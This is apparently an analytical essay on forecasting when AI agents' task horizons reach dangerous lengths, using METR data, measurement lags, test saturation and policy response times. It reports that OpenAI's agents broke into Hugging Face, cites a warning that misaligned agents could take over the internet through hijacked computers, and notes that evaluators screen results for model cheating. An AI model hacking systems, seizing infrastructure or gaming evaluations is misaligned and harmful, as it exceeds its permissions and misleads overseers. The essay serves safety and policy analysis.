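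In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR forecast that a one-month horizon would arrive around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. On the November trend, it would arrive in May 2027. The faster growth rate moved the forecast about as much as a tenfold error in the danger horizon would have at the old rate. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to doubts about real work. They had already calculated that the 2024–2025 growth rate would probably bring the date forward to 2027, or even late 2026.

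More analysis of the same data may not settle the growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable models of the trend fit METR's measurements equally well but give very different forecasts.

Changing the success standard can also change the growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as people. It finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Agents and people both fail more often on longer tasks, so their success curves slope the same way. When the curves are almost parallel, a small rise in the agents' curve greatly increases the task length at which the two cross. An analyst who switched to this standard but corrected only the starting point, and not the growth rate, would still get the date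 badly wrong.

The gap between benchmarks and real work raises the same problem. METR wrote in 2025 that it didn't know whether this gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. A constant factor delays every crossing date equally, but the gap seems to be widening. Naam finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The next table uses 50% success and an 18-fold gap that either stays fixed or keeps widening. The widening case assumes the horizon on real work doubles every five months, the pace implied by the success rates OpenAI reported for March and October.

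| Danger horizon | No gap | Constant gap | Widening gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work month | 7 months | 22 months | 31 months |
| Work year | 20 months | 35 months | 49 months |

The constant gap adds 15 months to both dates, while the widening gap adds 24 months to the first and 29 to the second. OpenAI's figures imply a doubling time of about 19 months at 80% success, and at that rate agents would take nearly 15 years to reach a work month. Two months of data can't support a forecast that long, and recent gains on freelance projects suggest that the gap may stop widening. But these figures show that we can infer little about the date from the size of today's gap.

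### Other kinds of work

The logarithmic argument works well for computer use, one of the domains in METR's 2025 study of horizons beyond its own suite. METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own suite, then solved for the horizon that matched the score. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter than for software but were growing at a similar rate, and METR put computer use about two years behind. The formula gives a similar lag, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at the four-month doubling time of that period.

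Uncertainty about the dangerous length moves the date more when a skill improves slowly, as in self-driving. Using a different method, METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold error in the dangerous length would move the date by five and a half years. If a dangerous project needed a skill that improved this slowly, agents that already had a 40-hour horizon in it would take 41 months to reach a work month, and agents that started at one hour would take 12 years.

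The study doesn't imply that fraud or negotiation improves as slowly as driving. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it had data on few domains with short horizons, and couldn't say whether those domains would catch up or stagnate. It also suspected that people build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make growth look faster than it is across all work.

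For some tasks, length predicts difficulty too weakly to give a date. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the figure means little because a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between how long tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If parts of a dangerous project are like this, adding up their hours won't predict when agents will be able to do them.

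### A small shift can still use up the warning

Forecasters can reasonably regard a 12-month error as small, but it matters to people who need to act before the crossing date. Starting from 40 hours, the trend would reach a danger horizon of 167 hours in seven months and one of 1,670 hours in 19 months. A safeguard that takes a year to prepare would be ready almost five months too late for the shorter horizon and seven months early for the longer one.

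The error was proportionally much smaller when METR introduced the measure. The table below compares early 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour and the doubling time was seven months, with October 2026.

| Danger horizon | From early 2025 | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 29 months away | passed about 4 months earlier |
| 167 hours | 52 months away | 7 months away |
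| 1,670 hours | 75 months away | 19 months away |

In early 2025, raising the danger horizon tenfold lengthened the projected wait by 45%, and even the lowest of the three horizons was more than two years away. It was fair to say then that the exact length hardly mattered, at least for a claim about the next decade. Claude Mythos Preview was measured at about 17 hours in spring 2026, and by October agents had passed that length.

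Overestimating the danger horizon is also more harmful than underestimating it. People who prepare for a horizon of 1,670 hours when the true figure is 167 lose 12 of the 19 months they expected to have. If the true figure is 17, they are already late. Underestimating the horizon leads people to take precautions earlier than necessary, which may be expensive but leaves them time to change course.

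If someone thinks the danger horizon lies between 17 and 1,670 hours, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain it, then they should see nearly a one-in-five chance that agents had passed it by October 2026. That chance rises by about four percentage points a month and reaches one half in May 2027. Evidence that ruled out every length below a work month would delay that date by only six months, but it would also remove the nearly one-in-five chance that it was already too late for a warning.

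## The delay between a capability and its published estimate

Every crossing date starts from a published horizon, and a published horizon is always somewhat out of date. By the time METR releases a figure, the model has usually been public for weeks and in use inside its developer for longer. The developer may already have something better. The measurement lag is the time between a capability first existing inside a developer and a published estimate of it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a lag of $L$ days means that the true frontier is about

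$$2^{L/110}$$

times the published figure, as long as growth stays on trend.

### From training to publication

The period of internal use is the hardest to put dates on, because developers rarely say when a model finished training. In November 2025, METR assumed a period of 60 days when it projected OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives some evidence of such a period but no dates. It says the model had already helped solve open problems in mathematics, and it quotes a customer that had already run its own tests on the model.

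Developers sometimes let an evaluator test a model before release. METR (2025) tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this way and published its horizon on the day the model came out.

METR first connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. For a model with public weights, METR also has to find a host that runs it reliably and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks. Staff then try the model on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures the model didn't cause. The main test is about 1,000 runs, which in theory take one day, but METR has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair. Software and staff then search the results for cheating, and several reviewers settle the doubtful cases. METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so faster computers alone would save little time.

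The table compares release dates with the dates on which METR published a horizon. The last column shows how much the frontier would grow during that delay at the November rate.

| Model | Released | Horizon published | Delay | Frontier growth |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days | 1.6× |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | none | none |
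| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days | 1.4× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days | 1.1× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 days | 1.4× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 days | 1.2× |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | about 79 days | 1.6× |

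Three of the four longest delays ended just as METR introduced a new set of tasks. METR introduced its enlarged suite on 29 January 2026 and published estimates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 within a week, so the wait for the suite probably delayed both estimates.

Jozefiak (2026) wrote in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* on 9 September that Astra had come out the week before. Counting from that release instead of from 1 October makes every crossing date about four weeks earlier. At the November rate, agents would reach a one-month horizon in mid-April 2027 instead of mid-May.

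Claude Mythos Preview was used internally for 60 days, and METR published its horizon estimate 31 days later. Those 91 days are 0.8 of a doubling, so when METR published the estimate of about 17 hours, the best unreleased model would have had a horizon of about 30 hours, or 1.8 times the published figure. For Astra, the delay was 139 days and the factor was 2.4. When METR reported its horizon of about a work week, the best unreleased model would have had a horizon of about 95 hours on the same trend, or more than two work weeks.

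The first published figure may also need correcting. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later, it lowered the estimate to 12 hours after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. The difference equals about a month of growth.

### When the tests run out

Even an instant evaluation would be of limited use if its tasks were too easy for the model. A test suite is saturated when models solve nearly all of its tasks, so it can no longer distinguish between stronger models. The January revision of METR's suite was meant to prevent this by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR's progress report for December to February already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had introduced the suite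 99 days earlier, which is less time than the frontier time horizon takes to double.

Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported. Suppose those five tasks all take 20 hours and a model solves three of them. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. With a success curve of slope 1, these results fit any 50% horizon from three and a half hours to 360 hours (just over two work months). Results on shorter tasks can rule out the low end, because a model with a three-hour horizon would fail many of them. They do much less to rule out the high end, because models with 60-hour and 300-hour horizons would both solve nearly all of them.

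This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, so the measurement could not distinguish between models 13 months apart on the trend. Cotra therefore declined to take that estimate literally.

A saturated suite can still give a lower bound. METR said that its suite could distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. But a horizon of 16 hours is 3.4 doublings short of a work month (167 hours), or about a year at the November rate. A suite with that ceiling could show that agents had passed 16 hours but give little indication of how close they were to a work month.

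METR's public log has no new model entries between 8 May and mid-August 2026, and the next major update came on 20 November. In October, Nguyen and Fithian were still analysing the 228-task suite. METR estimated a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. It also published its Frontier Risk Report in May and its assessment of Anthropic in early November, but these did not replace up-to-date horizons for named models.

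The 196 days between 8 May and 20 November are 1.8 doublings, enough for the frontier to grow about 3.5-fold. In that time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If METR added nothing to its chart until the November update, the longest horizon on the chart on 19 November was for a model released 226 days earlier. Adding 60 days of internal use before release makes the delay 2.6 doublings, so the unreleased frontier would be six times the published figure on trend.

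The trend held. Extrapolating from Claude Mythos Preview's 17 hours in April, using METR's January doubling time of 4.3 months, would have given about 37 hours for early September, and METR found about 40. But nobody could confirm this until November, and a sharp acceleration in June would also have gone unmeasured until then.

### Why longer tasks take so long to build

METR's remedy for saturation is to write longer tasks, but it normally measures a task's length by paying people to do it and timing them. If people succeeded at month-long tasks about one time in five, as METR's testers did at 12-hour tasks, and nobody gave up early, METR would need about 15 attempts to time three successes. One task would then take roughly 2,500 hours of paid work, which is more than a work year. Twenty such tasks would take 25 work years and cost about $5 million at an assumed $100 an hour.

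More money can pay for more human attempts at once but can't shorten any of them. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split up, so timing a person on a one-work-month task takes at least a calendar month. The frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would grow tenfold during a single attempt at a work-year task. If agents reach a horizon of one work year in spring 2028, people would have to start the matching tasks by spring 2027 for the timings to be ready, and METR would have to design and test those tasks before then.

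The alternative is to estimate how long a task would take, as METR already does for most of its longest tasks. METR bases these estimates on experts' judgment or the times of people who were checking that a task worked. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals of models' horizons by only 14%. That figure accounts for errors that differ from task to task. If METR's staff consistently overestimated how long month-long projects take, adding more estimated tasks wouldn't help, because every new estimate would also be too long.

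For an early warning, a prompt estimate of how long a task takes people is usually better than a late timing. If the estimates for all the longest tasks are 50% too high, the horizon will be 50% too long. That is an error of 0.6 doublings, which shifts the crossing date by about two months. Recruiting people, timing them on month-long tasks and replacing those who fail would probably take longer. A few full timings would still be worth the money, mainly because they could show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

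### Evidence that stays private

A finished measurement may not be published promptly. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR can stand behind the figure, so if it tests a model during internal use, the result for that named model waits until the developer releases it. METR's Frontier Risk Report avoided this wait by describing four companies' internal models together, but its evidence was still at least six weeks old when the report came out.

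METR also lacks the staff to measure everything. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and in August its page still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The omissions probably aren't random, because METR gives priority to evaluations that people will use to assess risks from autonomous AI. A model might be missing because it is unimportant or because METR was too busy to measure it.

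Bot Mutiny reported that METR's in-depth assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks. Covering four companies continuously in the same depth would take about ten people. Publication came 85 days after the team's first day, or 0.8 of a doubling. The accompanying review judged models that Anthropic had on 15 July, so by 5 November they were at least 113 days old.

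Anthropic let METR work inside the company on terms that allowed Anthropic to redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Outsiders don't know when the redacted evidence will become public, if ever.

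Anthropic says it withholds the details because they could speed up other developers. This concern deserves some weight, because if publishing a training method helped rivals catch up, the frontier might reach dangerous horizons sooner. But a horizon or a success rate would help a competitor much less than the method would, and OpenAI already publishes success rates for its own researchers' tasks. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. He wants developers to compete on how much they disclose.

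### Ways to shorten the delay

Testing models when developers first use them internally would shorten the lag most. If METR could start on that day, finish in two weeks and publish at once, the frontier would have grown by about 9% by publication, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. Developers would have to allow publication before release, perhaps without naming the model. There would also have to be enough evaluators to repeat the tests, since developers keep training models while they use them.

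An easier method is to add a margin to the published figure, as METR did in November 2025. The margin has to cover the wait for the next estimate as well as the age of the current one. If the total lag is 139 days, as for Astra, and the next estimate comes six months later, the frontier horizon could grow 7.7-fold in that time. A 40-hour horizon would become just over 300 hours. To be confident that no unreleased model would reach a work month before the next estimate, people would have needed to act when the published horizon was about 22 hours.

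Such a margin assumes that the trend continues, which is what a new measurement is supposed to check. If the doubling time had fallen to two months when OpenAI began using Astra internally, the horizon of the unreleased frontier would have reached about 195 hours by 20 November instead of 95. A margin based on the old rate would not have shown that the horizon had already reached one work month.

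Indices that combine many benchmarks can also give an early estimate. On 7 April 2026, the day Claude Mythos Preview was released, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the relation between such scores and METR's horizons to predict a horizon of about 16 hours. METR published its own estimate of about 17 hours a month later. Across the 14 reasoning models in the fit, the scores accounted for 98% of the variation in horizons.

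Similar forecasts in February had done worse. They put Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, at about eight to nine hours, but METR measured 12 hours for one and six and a half for the other. The estimate also depends on which index score is used. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored four points below Astra overall, according to Lee. If those four points represent the difference between 11.3 hours and 40, each point multiplies the horizon by about 1.4. Astra's software score is two points lower than its overall score, so using it would cut Astra's estimated horizon almost in half.

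An index also has to be fitted to METR's horizons, which were unreliable above 16 hours until the new suite arrived. The benchmarks in an index saturate too. OpenAI reported at launch that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. An index can fill a gap of a month or two, but measuring longer horizons still requires longer tasks.

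A legal duty to report could cover models that evaluators now see only with the developer's consent. If the duty began at public release, the 60-day delay from internal use would remain. If it began when a developer first used a model for its own research, a regulator could have results within weeks, including evidence that the company would redact from a public report. Officials could then act on the results, though the public might still have to wait for them.

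But a company whose tests are saturated could comply fully with a reporting requirement by stating that its new model, like the previous one, had solved every task. Raw success rates on its own researchers' tasks, grouped by estimated length, would be more useful, because the company already has this information and its researchers' work supplies new long tasks every week.

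## Warning time compared with how fast institutions act

Even if evaluators published every horizon promptly, institutions would still need time to act. An institution's response time runs from when it accepts a warning to when a measure is in force. Usable warning is the time from the warning's publication to the crossing date, minus that response time. If usable warning is negative, the measure comes too late even when the forecast was right.

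Take a danger horizon of one work month. At the November rate, public models would reach it 7.4 months after the release of a model with a 40-hour horizon. If developers use new models internally for two months before release, the first model with a one-month horizon would exist after 5.4 months. If evaluators publish the 40-hour figure a month after the release, 4.4 months remain. As a formula,

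$$U = d \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right) - \ell - m - R$$

where $U$ is usable warning, $\ell$ is the internal lead, $m$ is the publication delay and $R$ is the response time. In this case usable warning is positive only if $R$ is less than 4.4 months, or 1.2 doublings.

The warning from GPT-6 Astra was shorter than that, because METR didn't publish the model's horizon until 20 November, 2.6 months after its release. On the same trend, some developer would first have a model with a one-month horizon around mid-February 2027, 2.8 months after METR's report. By early December, about ten weeks of those 2.8 months remained.

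The two lags don't shrink when progress speeds up. If the horizon doubled every two months, it would grow from a work week to a work month in 4.1 months, and three months of lag would leave 1.1 months of warning. A 44% shorter doubling time would therefore cut the warning by 75%. A danger horizon of one work year gives more warning, about 17 months before subtracting any response time.

### How long responses take

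The table gives response times for several measures. The last column shows the longest published horizon at which each response could begin and still finish before any developer had a model with a one-month horizon. The calculation allows three months for the two lags.

| Measure | Period | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Published horizon at the start |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 | 10.9 | 3 minutes |
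| EU AI Act, proposal to duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 51 | 14.3 | 17 seconds |
| California's SB 53, bill to law in force | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 3.3 | 10 hours |
| White House Accord, signing to hiring auditors | 29 September to 31 December 2026 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 52 hours |
| White House Accord, signing to minimum standards | 29 September 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 43 hours |
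| British AI compact, if leaders adopt it at the end of 2027 | November 2026 to December 2027 | 13 | 3.6 | 8 hours |
| Nuclear test ban, first talks to treaty in force | October 1958 to October 1963 | 59 | 16.5 | 4 seconds |
| Nuclear test ban, final talks to treaty in force | July to October 1963 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 54 hours |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. Legislators wrote the current ones after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and developers had to comply from August 2025, 32 months (8.9 doublings) after that release. The Commission could fine them only from August 2026. Deadlines already in law can also be postponed. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The Act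 also covers products such as hiring software and medical devices, so a law covering only frontier models might take less time.

SB 53 is such a law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it took effect a year after it was introduced. But it built on SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 took effect 23 months, or 6.3 doublings of the task horizon, after SB 1047 was introduced.

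California's speed matters to the dispute over whether a federal AI law should override state laws, because a law that barred states from acting would remove one of the faster routes to binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

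The White House Accord is faster still, but it commits companies to much less. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies and the government took another 65 days, 0.6 of a doubling, to announce any dates for it. The companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If a first audit took as long as METR's 85-day assessment of Anthropic, its results would come out in late March 2027, about six weeks after some developer would first have a model with a one-month horizon.

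The accord's rows in the table also start at the signing, so they leave out the time spent persuading the signatories. If the Hugging Face attack prompted the accord, the response began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. The minimum standards are due 6.4 months, or 1.8 doublings, after that date.

International agreements are usually slower. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. If leaders adopted it at the end of 2027, public models would have passed a one-month horizon about eight months earlier, and governments would still have to turn the compact's principles into rules.

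The treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a more hopeful precedent, at least in its last stage. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in Geneva in October 1958. For years they failed to agree on inspections, which they needed mainly to detect underground tests. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks. The treaty was in force by October. Governments could perhaps move as fast on AI if they had already done the technical work and left out whatever they couldn't verify.

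Companies can act faster than any of these institutions because one group of managers controls the computers. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face attack, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Axios published the article at most 34 days, or 0.3 of a doubling time, after the agents' activity began. In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November, 0.7 of a doubling time later.

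Companies can adopt these measures within 4.4 months, but each measure covers only one company, which can later reverse it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

### Why a steady trend may not prompt action

Exponential growth looks small from one day to the next. At the November rate, the horizon grows by about 21% a month. On the gentlest of the invented risk curves ($k$ = 1), the chance that agents are capable enough for a given route to loss of control is 19% at a horizon of 40 hours and about three percentage points higher a month later. A legislator who postpones a vote by a month can reasonably think that little has changed, and can think so again the next month. Without anyone deciding to wait that long, these delays can add up to 7.4 months, by which time the chance is 50%.

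The last date on which an institution could start and still finish in time can therefore pass unnoticed. METR first published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. On the later trend, some developer would have a model with a one-month horizon almost exactly a year after that. A legislature that needed as long as California took with SB 53 would have had to introduce its bill around February 2026, when the frontier horizon was about 12 hours, still below METR's 20-hour bound.

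In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), the essay describes earlier years when AI companies could see where the exponential was heading but policymakers looked only at what AI could do at the time. Developers who worried about the risks therefore asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview had changed this by making the risks undeniable.

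This account is convenient for a company that might otherwise have to explain why it had asked for so little. Policy didn't move much faster afterwards. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests covering loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He was still outlining what legislation might contain at the end of November, by which time the frontier horizon could have tripled.

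Incidents seem to have influenced people more than the trend in task horizons did. Axios reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In September, Amodei called for slower progress, saying that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that the attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. That is 1.7 to 3.3 doublings of the task horizon, so legislation prompted by the attack might be finished in time if the process is short, but not if it takes as long as the EU's.

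Disputed evidence also gives officials a reason to wait. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update under a title that describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The next day, Naam argued that charts like METR's are badly wrong about real work, so an official who wanted to postpone a decision could already cite a serious critic.

foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve rather than the latest point, because it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. The difference is worth only a month and a half at the November rate. This is good advice about measurement error, but it doesn't answer Naam, who disputes the slope itself. Officials would have to decide what to do while experts still disagree about the slope, which is easier if they have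 chosen their responses beforehand.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A steady trend lets institutions decide what they will do at each level before anyone knows exactly when agents will reach it. The published horizon at which a response must begin is

$$H_{\text{trigger}} = H^* \times 2^{-(R+\ell+m)/d}$$

The last column of the table of response times uses this calculation. If the danger horizon is one work month and a response takes 12 months, the trigger for starting the response is a horizon of about nine hours. Few governments would pass a demanding law based on a nine-hour horizon.

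But much of the response can start before there is strong evidence. Suppose a government does nine of the 12 months of work in advance, drafting the law, hiring inspectors and working out what access they need, and leaves only the last three months of work until after the trigger. The trigger then rises from a task horizon of nine hours to 53. People who doubt the trend lose little by agreeing to this, because if horizons stall at 45 hours, the burdensome final three months of work never start.

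The EU AI Act already works this way in one respect. Its rules presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. In two weeks, the horizon goes through 0.13 of a doubling. A threshold based on computing power can also trigger action quickly because the developer can predict before training ends that a model will cross it, without waiting for a horizon measurement. But computing power tracks ability only loosely. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match older models that were well above it.

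A horizon is closer to the ability people worry about, but it is harder to keep measuring. A rule that required a confirmed 43-hour horizon could not have taken effect between May and November 2026, while METR's suite was saturated, however capable agents were. Acting once evaluators can no longer rule out that horizon would be safer. Developers would then have a reason to pay for harder tests rather than delay them.

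Writing the definitions also takes time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier models. It finds that the proposal is far more specific about overriding other laws than about thresholds, measurement methods and the bodies that would assess models, although everything else depends on these three. The Institute concludes that most of what the regime needs doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. A government could do this work long before any trigger is reached.

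Rehearsals could show which parts of a response take longer than people expect. A developer might practise cutting its research agents off from a new model, and a regulator might practise deciding from incomplete results whether to block a release. Amodei's November essay mentions that the United States has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. Officials would be better off testing it with an invented incident before they need it for a real one.

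### Slowing the trend instead

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its more than 1,200 signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request is another kind of advance preparation because, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories were asking for a way to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

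In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on developers to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework with independent checks, because progress was likely to speed up further. The letter didn't present the framework as a replacement for laws.

Amodei's November essay contains the most specific plan. The plan would require companies to assess risks and submit to outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

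A wait of 60 to 90 days is 0.5 to 0.8 of a doubling, but it would delay the frontier by less than that because people and older models could keep improving the next system in the meantime. The delay depends on how much the newest model would have sped up research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. The median delay was about two months for a Superhuman AI Researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for an AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work, though the distributions were wide. The second delay is presumably longer because successive generations of models each have to wait.

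The next table compares this with other ways to gain usable warning, again for a danger horizon of one work month.

| Change | Time gained |
|---|---:|
| Publishing on the release date instead of a month later | 1 month |
| Testing at first internal use and publishing two weeks later | 2.5 months |
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | up to about 2 months |
| A doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 | 7 months |
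| Doing nine months of a 12-month response before the trigger | 9 months |

Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by two months, and it would probably delay a nearer milestone, such as a horizon of one work month, by less. On these figures, prompt testing gains about as much time as the waiting period, and preparation gains several times more. The waiting period would also leave room for the one to two weeks METR needs for testing, so evaluators could finish before a new model began speeding up research.

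Amodei also wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. A year or two is 3.3 to 6.7 doublings, many times longer than the proposed wait. The agency would have to lengthen the wait, or the government would have to limit progress in other ways, to get close to that much extra time.

Anthropic's voluntary version is much weaker. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks if they continued throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three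 days because Anthropic's research continues during it, although Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect. He still sees the 14-day wait as useful practice.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher, comparing Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, less than the time the horizon takes to double. The driver comparison is fair if Anthropic never goes beyond 14 days, but Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first step.

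According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's wait shows that he is partly right. But if one company slows down and its rivals don't, the frontier moves almost as fast as before and the public gets hardly any more warning. Companies would have to slow down together, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for instance, can prevent rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

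Axios reported in December that Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This charge is more plausible for the risk assessments and permanent outside evaluators than for the waiting period. The first two cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, while the waiting period mainly affects companies that already lead, including Anthropic.

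In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that companies can't be relied on to restrain themselves, and notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei likens outside evaluators to supervisors working inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing can still shorten the measurement lag by reporting early, but it can't make a company respond.

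Penalties need legislation, and Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country could last long enough, even if Congress passed the proposals. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the US lead over China, and therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

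Both accept that international coordination would help, but a deal would need a way to check that each country complied. That problem delayed the test ban for almost five years, until negotiators left out the tests that were hardest to detect. AI research inside a company's own data centres may be just as hard to detect, but leaving it out would exempt the work that a slowdown is supposed to limit.

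## Earlier exponential trends that were heeded or ignored

An institution can respond to a trend in time only if its leaders believe the trend. Experiments suggest that most people underestimate exponential growth even when shown the numbers. But officials have sometimes acted early on such growth, and have sometimes acted late even though their experts understood it well.

### How far people underestimate growth

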